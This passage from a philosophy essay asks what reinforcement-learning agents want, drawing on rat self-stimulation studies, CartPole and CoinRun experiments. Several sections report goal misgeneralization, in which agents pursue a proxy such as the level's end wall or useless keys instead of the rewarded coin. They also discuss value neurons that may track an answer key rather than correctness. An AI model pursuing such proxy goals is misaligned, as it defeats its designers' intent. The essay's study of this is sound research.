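- The **sensor agent** has a fixed module that looks for the orange colour of the juice in the agent's observations and produces r = 1 when it finds it.
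- The **button agent** gets r = 1 when a person who is watching sees juice arrive and presses a button.
- The **recogniser agent** has a network that has learned, from many examples, to represent whether juice is present. A module produces r = 1 when the network represents juice.

While everything works and the person pays attention, the four agents receive the same reward r at every step, compute the same errors and press the lever equally often. This makes them more alike than the agents that had equal errors but different rewards. To tell them apart, one has to interfere with what they see or with where r comes from, since resetting their critics wouldn't be enough. After long training, with V(D) at 1, the error when juice is due would be as follows.

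| What happens | Simulator agent | Sensor agent | Button agent | Recogniser agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice comes, but the agent's observations don't show it | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| No juice comes, but the observations show juice | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Juice comes, but nobody outside sends a reward | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Clear juice comes instead of orange | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0, if the network recognises it |

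The argument from needs doesn't distinguish the agents, because none of them needs juice. The argument about ready-made worth separates the simulator and button agents, which receive a finished number, from the other two. The argument from representation divides them in roughly the same way, but it also gives a reason for the division.

That reason answers the suggestion that the simulator agent and its reward rule could count as one creature. The rule reads a variable in the simulator that is set to "true" when juice arrives. That variable is the juice, or as close to juice as the simulated world gets, rather than a representation of it, so it can't misrepresent whether juice has arrived. Counting the agent and the rule as one creature would therefore put the rule inside the creature without adding a representation. The sensor agent's observations, by contrast, can be wrong, as the second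 row of the table shows.

The case of the button agent is less clear, because the person pressing the button does represent the juice and can get it wrong. Still, it seems more natural to say that she is training the program than that the two together form a system that wants juice, since she may not care about juice and may be pressing the button because someone pays her to.

On the original reward theory, the recogniser agent meets the definition because its representation of juice contributes to the signal that changes its dispositions. The simulator and button agents don't. The sensor agent does if the orange colour in its observations counts as a perceptual representation of juice. Its crude signal and fixed rule may not disqualify it, since some of an animal's responses to taste also start from quite crude signals, and a newborn's liking for sugar is at least as fixed as a designer's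 rule.

The revised theory is stricter than it first appeared. In all four agents, the critic responds to the light by predicting reward, which meets most of Pober's requirements. But he also requires a real connection inside the animal between the cue and the desired thing. If the desire includes representations as parts, he says, it has to include one of the cue, one of the thing and the link between them. Each agent's critic links the light only to a number. The simulator and button agents have no representation of juice. The recogniser agent has one, but the critic's value for the light doesn't depend on it, since V(L) would still be 1 if the designer deleted the network between trials. To meet the condition, the agent would need something more, such as a model that predicts juice from the light.

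Pober isn't sure that a desire must have representations as parts, and suggests that it might get its content by being like a keyhole of the right shape. Under that looser condition, even the simulator agent might count as wanting juice, because its critic responds to something that does predict juice. But he also writes that without a real connection between the cue and the juice, it makes no sense to identify the desire with a response to the cue, so the strict reading seems closer to what he means. On that reading, none of the four, as described, wants juice.

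People who explain desire in terms of action will find it odd to distinguish between agents that behave identically. The reward theorist can reply that they behave identically only while nothing goes wrong. If someone showed all four agents false evidence of juice day after day, the recogniser agent would go on as before, while the simulator agent's critic would gradually stop predicting reward.

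### Rats that work for brain stimulation

The button agent has a close counterpart in an experiment by the psychologist James Olds. According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir *James Olds* (1999), Olds put a rat with an electrode in its brain in an open field and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. He noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last burst.

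*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) tested the effect with a lever. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, rats pressed it repeatedly for only a brief pulse of current to the septal area, about as often as animals press for natural rewards. Olds and Milner inferred that the stimulation was rewarding in itself. The learning took place inside the rat even though a machine supplied the current.

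The current did not necessarily work by producing a dopamine signal, because an electrode stimulates whatever is near it. *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* (2020) argues that dopamine neurons are not a necessary step in how an animal evaluates and pursues brain stimulation. Newer experiments use light to activate dopamine neurons specifically. In one, described in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (2013), mice quickly learned to press a lever for five seconds of stimulation. When the researchers swapped the working and dummy levers, the mice they tested changed levers too. The researchers also found no effect of "satiety", so the mice didn't seem to get their fill. This counts further against the argument from needs, because the stimulation meets no bodily need.

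An animal will learn from a signal and work for it even when the signal's source is entirely artificial. It is less clear what the animal wants. It might want the stimulation, the sensation that comes with it, or nothing, if the stimulation has merely strengthened a habit of pressing the lever.

Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons* by activating rats' dopamine neurons for a second at a time with either 20 or 50 pulses of light. The slower rate is close to how fast these neurons fire during a natural prediction error, although the natural signal is shorter.

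Each rat first heard two sounds, one that came with sugar pellets and one that came with stimulation. It then learned to press one lever for pellets and another for stimulation. At first every press earned pellets or stimulation, but later the rat had to press five times on average, and then ten. The six rats in the 20-pulse group worked for stimulation when one press was enough, but largely stopped as the required number of presses rose, although they still worked for pellets. The five rats in the 50-pulse group kept working for both.

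Finally, the researchers played the sounds while neither lever produced anything. A sound that merely made a rat more eager should increase pressing on both levers, while a sound that brought a particular outcome to mind should make the rat favour the lever that used to produce that outcome. The pellet sound made both groups favour the pellet lever. The stimulation sound made the 50-pulse rats favour the stimulation lever but had no clear effect on the 20-pulse rats.

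In a blocking experiment with nine rats, 20 pulses of the slower stimulation at the moment of reward still made the rats learn about an otherwise redundant sound. Millard and colleagues then gave the rats an aversion to the food that had followed this sound by making them ill after they ate it. The rats responded less to the sound afterward, so they had learned that it led to that particular food, not just that it was good.

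Millard and colleagues conclude that a prediction error of natural size can produce learning without itself being a reward. This conflicts with the simple algorithm, in which an extra error of 1 has the same effect as an extra reward of 1. But the lever results alone don't establish their conclusion. Suppose 20 pulses are worth 0.2 to a rat and the effort of each press subtracts 0.05. The rat gains 0.15 if one press is enough but loses 0.3 if it needs ten. It would then give up even though the stimulation had some value. In support of this explanation, 20 pulses released less dopamine in the accumbens than 50 pulses or a food pellet did, although 20 and 50 pulses made the neurons fire about equally often in total. The missing response to the sound is stronger evidence for the researchers' conclusion. Six rats are too few to rule out a small effect, but the researchers found the same thing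 in a second set of animals.

### What the rats want, and whether the agent is like them

The 50-pulse rats seem to want the stimulation, or whatever they sense when they get it. They work about as hard for it as for food, and hearing a sound that predicts the stimulation makes them seek it specifically. On the revised theory, this is a desire because the rats have a cue, a representation of an outcome and a link between the two.

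The original theory has more trouble with these rats. The light activates the dopamine neurons whatever the rat represents, so it isn't clear that any representation contributes to the signal. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply, as for heroin, that the stimulation isn't constituted as a reward. But the rats don't behave like Radioman, since they keep track of which lever produces which outcome. Perhaps the stimulation causes a sensation, and the rat's representation of the sensation then adds to the signal, but the experiment doesn't show that.

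*Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement* (2024) gives some reason to think that having something to perceive helps. Rats poked their noses into a port to turn on a laser that stimulated their dopamine neurons. Those that also got a sensory cue with each stimulation made many more extra pokes while the laser was on, when more pokes earned nothing. The cue might have given them a clearer outcome to pursue, or just made them more excited.

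The rats in the blocking experiment are a better guide to ordinary learning. Researchers supplied the teaching signal from outside, and the rats learned about food. They could do this because they already represented the food, and the signal strengthened a connection to it. If they wanted anything as a result, it was the food, not the signal.

On de Font-Reaulx's view, the laser in a rat's brain produces misleading evidence of value, which a creature that knew about the laser could discount. In a formal version of the view, the agent has several hypotheses about what is valuable and updates its confidence in them by Bayes' rule. For example, suppose it starts by thinking that pressing is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, and that the signal is right 80% of the time. One positive signal raises its confidence in 1 to 80%, and a second raises it to about 94%. If the agent then discovers that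 a laser produced both signals, its confidence should return to 50%.

The button agent can't discount a reward given by mistake, because it has no hypotheses about why r was 1. If the person presses the button by accident, the agent's value estimates rise, and they fall again only when later outcomes are worse than it predicted. A rat may not be able to reason about lasers either, but a person who learned that a drug had made a dull film seem wonderful might well stop wanting to see it again.

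In one respect, the button agent's situation is more natural than the rat's. The button supplies r, and the agent still subtracts the reward it expected, so an expected press produces no error. The laser acts on the dopamine neurons, which is more like setting δ directly. If external control ruled out desire, it would do so for the rat before the agent. Since the 50-pulse rats do seem to want something, external control probably isn't what rules out desire in the agent.

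Unlike the button agent, the rat has a set of representations for the signal to work on. Without them, the rat's pressing would simply grow stronger whenever the laser came on, much like the behavior of one of Sinhababu's Creatures of Habit. The rat's desire is therefore good evidence that an outside source doesn't rule out desire, but it isn't evidence that the button agent wants anything.

### Learning, wanting, and wanting something in particular

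"Enough" can mean enough for learning, for desire, or for a desire with a definite content. Whatever its source, an internal signal is enough for learning if it changes the agent's dispositions in the right way. All four agents learn equally well, and so would an agent whose r came from a random number generator that happened to output 1 whenever juice arrived.

Under the reward theories, an agent can have a desire only if there is some P that it represents. The simulator and button agents have no suitable P, so on the original theory they learn without wanting anything. They don't have even an unspecified desire, unlike a restless person who may not know what she wants. If the theory is right, there is something that her reward system would treat as a reward when she represented it.

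The sensor agent could meet the requirement for desire without wanting anything definite. Its module responds to orange in the agent's observations. In training, orange always meant juice, and the juice was always sweet and always followed a press, so all of these descriptions fit every reward the agent has received. The agent may well have a desire, since something it represents contributes to its learning signal, but nothing so far determines whether the desire is for juice or for a patch of orange.

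## What the desires of such an agent would be about

The same doubt about content arises in pole balancing, one of the oldest tests of actor-critic learning. Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) built a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. It combined two simple learning elements, an early actor and an early critic, and its only feedback was a penalty when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of the track.

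In the common modern version, the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the agent instead receives a reward of 1 at every step, including the step on which it fails. An episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from vertical, when the cart reaches the edge of the display, or after 500 steps. An optional setting gives rewards like those of 1983, with 0 for each ordinary step and −1 for the last.

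In both versions, the agent gets the same reward on an ordinary step whether the pole is vertical or leaning at 11 degrees. The angle matters only because an angle that is too large ends the episode.

The two versions look like opposites, since one contains only rewards and the other only a punishment, but for learning they are almost the same. Suppose the agent will fail on the Tth step from now. The correct value of its present state is

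V = −γᵀ⁻¹ with the penalty, and

V = 1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹ = (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) with the modern rewards.

With γ = 0.9, an agent that will fail in 10 steps has a value of −0.39 in the penalty version and 6.5 in the modern one. If it will fail in 20 steps, the values are −0.14 and 8.8. The modern value is always 10 plus nine times the penalty value. If the critics' starting estimates are related in the same way, the modern agent's errors are nine times as large at every step, and the two agents would behave identically if the modern actor's step size were a ninth of the penalty actor's. This ignores the limit of 500 steps. Arpaly and Schroeder distinguish desires from aversions, but we could not tell from the agent's behaviour whether it wants to keep going or is averse to failing.

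### What the pole balancer might want

The agent might want the pole to be upright, which is the most obvious candidate and what the designer wants, or it might want the episode to continue, high numbers, or sensor readings that stay within a certain range. In training, these nearly always occur together. One occurs without the others only if something unusual happens, as in these cases with the modern rewards.

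| What happens | Pole upright | Episode continues | Reward keeps coming | Readings in the usual range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cart runs off the track with the pole vertical | Yes | No | No | No |
| The pole falls, but the designer has removed the rule that ends the episode | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The designer sets every reward to 0 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The sensors stick at "upright" while the pole falls | No | No | No | Yes |

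The second case is a problem for the obvious answer. Without the rule that ends the episode, an agent gets as much reward when the pole lies flat as when it is balanced, so one trained from scratch would have no reason to learn to balance it.

### Where the content could come from

On Schroeder's theory, a desire gets its content from perception or thought, so a person who can see that a pole is upright can also want it to be upright.

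This limits what the agent could want. Its usual input is four numbers, for the position and speed of the cart and the angle and turning speed of the pole. None of them represents an episode, so the agent couldn't want the episode to continue unless it had learned to represent that internally. But Schroeder's theory doesn't determine whether a desire would be about the angle of the pole or the sensor's reading of it, because that depends on what the input represents.

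As in the juice agent, what the agent represents affects δ only through the critic. So the features the critic responds to are the best place to look for the content of the agent's desires, although this suits Pober's theory better than Schroeder's.

Shea has a theory of how such features get their content, which Rupert (2021) summarises in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a commentary on Shea's book of the same name. A system has a task function if it reliably brings about some outcome in varied conditions, and if evolution, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's own persistence has made that behaviour stable. An internal state represents a feature of the world if its correlation with that feature best explains how the behaviour became stable. In Rupert's example, people learn to sort images into two kinds, and some of their internal states come to correlate with particular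 images. Those states represent the images because the correlation explains why the sorting succeeded and earned reward.

Tan applies the theory to the pole balancer and takes the agent's task function to be keeping the pole upright. This gives a good reason to reject sensor readings as the content of its desire, because keeping the readings in range helped the agent only when they matched the pole. But her description of the task is too narrow, since running off the track with the pole vertical also counted as failure in training. The argument against sensor readings can also be used against her own answer, because keeping the pole upright helped only by keeping the episode going, which helped only by bringing more reward.

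A defender of Tan can reply that the pole explains the agent's particular choices. "The pole is leaning left" explains why a push to the left works, whereas "the episode is continuing" doesn't explain any one push. This seems right, but it supports the view that something like the agent's beliefs are about the pole, and leaves open what the agent wants.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, his reply to Rupert and two other reviewers, Shea limits his theory to cases simpler than beliefs, desires and conscious states. He has no argument that the content of those states works differently, but thinks the simpler cases are hard enough. He defends applying the theory to systems as simple as the pole balancer. John Krakauer, one of the reviewers, had objected that real representation requires a model that can operate separately from current input. Shea answers that meeting this requirement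 may help us tell that a system has representations, but doesn't determine whether it has them. A simple system can have them even if we could explain its behaviour without mentioning them.

Dretske's view, as Butlin presents it, is that a state represents what learning has recruited it to indicate. When the bird learns to peck at red pellets, learning connects a visual state to pecking, and Dretske is willing to call that state a belief that there are pellets in front of the bird. On this view, a thermostat has no such belief because its designer made the connection. For the same reason, a hand-written program could balance the pole as well as the agent does and still represent nothing. Daniel Dennett asked why learning should matter so much when evolution or design could establish the same connection.

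On this view, a state in the pole balancer that correlates with a leftward lean counts as a belief about the lean. The natural extension to desire is that the agent wants whatever outcome caused the state to be recruited. But the upright pole, the continuing episode and the reward all occurred together in training, so this extension doesn't determine which of them the agent wants.

Shea and Dretske both hold that content depends on the past, which is hard to reconcile with Schroeder's emphasis on how a creature is organised now. If a freak accident produced an exact copy of a trained agent, the copy would have the same connections between its inputs and its learning signal. But on their views its inputs would at first represent nothing, so it would want nothing. Tan points out that on Shea's theory the copy could acquire content by learning from its own experience.

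### Looking inside a critic

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an actor-critic agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past saws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end of each level. The coin was the only reward, so the critic's value for a scene estimated the probability of finishing the level, with a small discount for delay.

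The researchers used a method called integrated gradients to divide this value among the features of one hidden layer. They raised the layer's activity in small steps from zero to its actual level and added up how much each feature changed the value along the way. The contributions sum to the difference between the value of the scene and the value when the layer's activity is zero. Coins usually contributed positively, and saws and enemies negatively.

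Some of the critic's mistakes support this reading. At one point the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step, because the network treated a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin. At another it fell from 94% to 85%, because the network treated the crouching character as a saw. Both errors were too brief to affect what the agent did.

Hilton and colleagues then edited the network so that later layers no longer received the saw feature. Over 10,000 levels, the share that the agent failed by hitting a saw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures caused by enemies hardly changed. When the researchers made the saws invisible, the agent failed 32.20% of levels by hitting one, so it must have had other ways of detecting saws besides that feature. In another copy of the network, they removed a feature for enemies moving left, and failures caused by those enemies rose from 0.16%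 to 4.69%.

The theories of content agree fairly well about saws. The feature correlates with saws, the correlation helps explain the agent's success, and the agent learned to use the feature partly because of that correlation. If the feature is a perceptual representation, a reward theorist can use its content too. The theories agree because saws appeared in many different places in the training levels, so few other things consistently appeared with them.

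The coin is a harder case because in training it always appeared at the end of the level. Hilton and colleagues give an example. Suppose the value should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view, with both a coin and a long wall there. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The two networks would give nearly the same values throughout training, but someone who read desires directly from these contributions would say that the first likes walls and the second dislikes them.

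A critic may also respond to things unrelated to the task. When Hilton and colleagues trained agents on only 100 levels, the agents finished more than 99.9% of those levels but only 62 to 64% of new ones. The value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left. The network's features focused on irrelevant background objects, but it would be absurd to say that the agents wanted those objects.

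### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues also tested the critic by comparing the average value it assigned to 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. When they measured how sensitive the value was to each part of the image, the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin.

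A simple critic shows how this can happen. Suppose it estimates value as a weighted sum of two features, one for the coin, with a strength of 1, and one for the wall, which fills more of the screen and has a strength of 2. Both weights start at 0, and the correct value when both are in view is 1. After each error, the critic changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its feature. The wall's weight therefore grows twice as fast as the coin's, and it is also multiplied by twice the strength. When the total reaches 1, the wall contributes 0.8 and the coin 0.2, although the designer rewards only the coin.

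If the designer then adds some levels with only a coin and others with only a wall, the errors gradually change these contributions to 1 for the coin and 0 for the wall. If the agent had seen coins without walls from the start, the wall would have gained nothing when it later appeared beside the coin, for the same reason that the added sound gains nothing in a blocking experiment.

Real agents respond to varied training in a similar way. Langosco and colleagues found that agents followed the coin much more often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues varied the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and their agent then went to coins anywhere in the level.

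The experiments by Hilton and by Langosco seem to conflict on whether the coin affects the critic, but they used different networks and slightly different versions of the game. Hilton's misidentified shape was also next to a wall, and it raised the value by only 3 percentage points, though the value had little room to rise further. A critic could respond to coins a little and still assign most of the value to the end of the level. Both experiments are several years old and used small networks trained on one game, so they show what can happen inside an actor-critic agent but don't establish what usually happens.

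### A wrong goal or a mistake about the coin

Langosco and colleagues describe their agent as pursuing a different goal from the one the designer rewarded. They define this by behaviour, as acting competently in a way that fits some other reward function, so they aren't claiming that the agent has desires. Someone who thinks it does might conclude that it wants to reach the end of the level.

Shea's theory suggests a different conclusion. Tan explains that, on this theory, a state represents whatever most directly explains its usefulness. A frog's visual state correlates with small dark objects, but responding to them helps frogs only because such objects are usually food, so the state represents food. Similarly, responding to the wall helped the agent only because the coin was beside it. By this reasoning, the wall feature represents the coin, and an agent that goes to the end of a level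 when the coin is elsewhere still wants the coin but is mistaken about where it is.

This description is coherent, and people sometimes make similar mistakes, such as walking to the old address of a shop that has moved. But a person would normally stop if she saw the shop across the road, whereas the agent runs past a coin in plain view, and the critic's value hardly changes. The description also implies that training with the right reward could almost never produce the wrong desire, because whatever the agent goes for will represent what the designer rewarded.

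Rupert's more general objection to Shea is that cognitive science doesn't aim to explain success in particular. It also explains delusions, or why someone throws a broken can-opener across the room, and calling these successes or failures adds little. Shea replies that misrepresentation explains how behaviour goes wrong, and that "success" in his sense needn't be good, since correct representations can help a person stab someone. This reply works for the frog, but whether the CoinRun agent's run to the wall is a failure depends on whether the agent was trying to get the coin, which is the point in dispute.

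### Signs of reward and means to it

A critic assigns value to anything that predicts reward, whether or not the agent wants it for its own sake. In CoinRun, the wall only accompanied the reward. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent used keys to open chests and earned a reward for each one it opened. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the delay reduced its discounted reward.

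The agent seems to have come to want keys for their own sake, as a miser who first wanted money for what it could buy comes to want the money itself. But it may instead never have learned that a key can be useless. Inspecting the critic won't show which explanation is right, because it would assign a high value to keys in either case.

Katz's test for intrinsic desire is whether something keeps its power when it no longer predicts anything else. If the agent keeps learning in levels where keys open nothing, the value of keys will fall to 0. The value of the wall will also fall if the coin is never beside it.

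Taken to its limit, though, the test seems to imply that every desire is for high numbers. If the designer stopped rewarding coins and rewarded mushrooms instead, the agent would learn to seek mushrooms, given enough exploration. It would abandon anything except reward itself. Schroeder can answer that changing the rule changes what the agent constitutes as a reward, and so replaces its desire. Seeking mushrooms afterwards then doesn't show that it only ever wanted the number, just as a person who comes to love opera after a brain injury needn't have wanted dopamine all along.

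### Features that the critic shares with the actor

Hilton's edits show that the saw feature affects the agent's behavior, but that effect may not depend on the critic's use of the feature. The critic and the actor share every layer of the network except the last, which has one unit for the value and nine for the actions, so removing the feature affected both. The agent may have hit more saws only because its actor could no longer detect them as well.

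If the same coin feature feeds both the critic and the actor, the agent may move towards coins only because the actor responds to them, whatever the critic predicts. This possibility matters for Pober's theory. Langosco and colleagues' agents share most of their visual processing between the critic and the actor.

The obvious way to separate them is to change only the connections into the value unit, so that seeing a coin lowers the value instead of raising it. With learning switched off, the agent would behave as before, since its actor doesn't use the value. With learning on, a step that brought a coin into view would produce a negative error, and the actor would become less likely to repeat it. Collecting the coin would still produce a large positive error, so the critic's original response to coins would eventually return. If the agent began to avoid coins in the meantime, that would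 show that the critic's response to them affects what the agent learns to do.

### When the critic and the actor disagree

The critic and the actor can also respond to different things in the same scene. Langosco and colleagues tested this with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The critic's value was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the actor had also been seeking that spot, the agent would have stopped there or gone back. Instead, it kept running right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. The researchers conclude that the critic had learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

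The agent in the coin game is the clearest evidence that "what does the agent want?" may have no single answer. If its desires are in the critic, as Pober's theory holds, it wants to be at the wall. If they are in its dispositions to act, it wants to move right. On Schroeder's original theory, the best candidate is the coin, because the coin produces the reward. But the game, not the agent, detects the coin and sends the reward, so strictly the agent may want nothing. The designer wanted it to collect coins, and its behaviour in training gave no sign that anything was wrong.

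Further learning could reduce the disagreement, but not in a predictable direction, and it would not reveal what the agent had wanted all along. Suppose the critic's value is 9 at the wall and 4 beyond it, and γ is close to 1. Passing through the wall then produces an error of about −5, which makes the actor less likely to do it again and also lowers the critic's value for being at the wall, from 9 to 6.5 if α = 0.5. If the actor learns quickly and the critic slowly, the agent might spend some time standing at the wall. With the speeds reversed, it might stop valuing the wall before its behaviour changed.

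People's expectations and habits can also conflict. A man who wants to go to the beach on a Saturday may drive towards his old office out of habit. We can usually tell which of the two reflects his desire, because when he notices he will turn round and be annoyed with himself. The CoinRun agent has no comparable reaction. When it passes through the wall, its predicted reward drops, but with learning switched off the drop has no further effect.

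### Changing one feature at a time

The best evidence about what such an agent desires comes from changing one feature while holding the reward and everything else fixed. We can test the critic by comparing the values it assigns to scenes that differ only in whether they contain a coin, a wall, or both. We can test the actor by putting the coin and the wall in different places and seeing which way the agent goes. If the critic's values depended on the coin and not the wall, and the agent went to the coin wherever it was, that would be evidence that the agent desires the coin rather than the end of the level.

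The pole balancer allows similar tests. A designer could train an agent in a simulator where a falling pole sometimes ends the episode and sometimes doesn't, with a signal in the input to show which rule applies. If the agent's critic gave a low value to a falling pole only when the fall would end the episode, that would be evidence that the agent's desire is about the episode continuing rather than the pole staying upright. To test whether the desire is about the pole or the sensor readings, the designer could add a second sensor and sometimes make the first one faulty. An agent that learned to ignore the faulty sensor would be tracking something beyond any one reading.

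When several features vary together, looking at a single feature can mislead a researcher, even one who measures the learning signal directly. Some dopamine neurons in mice may have separate errors for different features, and a designer could give an artificial agent a separate error for each feature too. But if the two features were a coin and a wall that always appeared together, the errors would still reflect how the critic happened to divide the credit between the coin and the wall.

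An agent's choice between two features may also reveal a bias that training never tested. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. When the red line didn't block its way, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. This suggests colour mattered more to the agent than shape. The result doesn't show that the agent wanted yellow things all along and was indifferent to lines, because every yellow thing it had been rewarded for reaching was also a line.

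*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, treats this kind of ambiguity as something for the designer to resolve. It describes an agent that keeps learning in levels where the coin is in new places, without any information about reward there. The agent forms two hypotheses about what the true reward might have been, and a person picks the right one by looking at example images. The method can make the agent follow the coin, but only because the person supplies information missing from the original rewards. If the agent then wants coins, it does so partly because of the person's choice.

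The same question applies to the value neurons that Xu and colleagues reported in language models in 2026, which track whether the model is likely to reach the right answer to a maths problem. In training, an answer earned reward when it matched an answer key, so the neurons could be tracking either correctness or agreement with the key. A researcher could separate these by training a model with a key that contains one consistent mistake, such as always rounding down. If the neurons became more active as the model approached the wrongly rounded answer, they would be tracking the key.

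Even thorough tests might not determine a single content for the agent's desire. If the CoinRun agent responds equally to coins and to yellow discs of the same size, one could say that it wants yellow discs, or that it wants coins and can't tell them apart from discs. A person who mistakes a disc for a coin can discover the mistake by trying to spend it. A coin in CoinRun has no use beyond the reward it brings, so if discs brought the same reward, there would be no mistake for the agent to discover.
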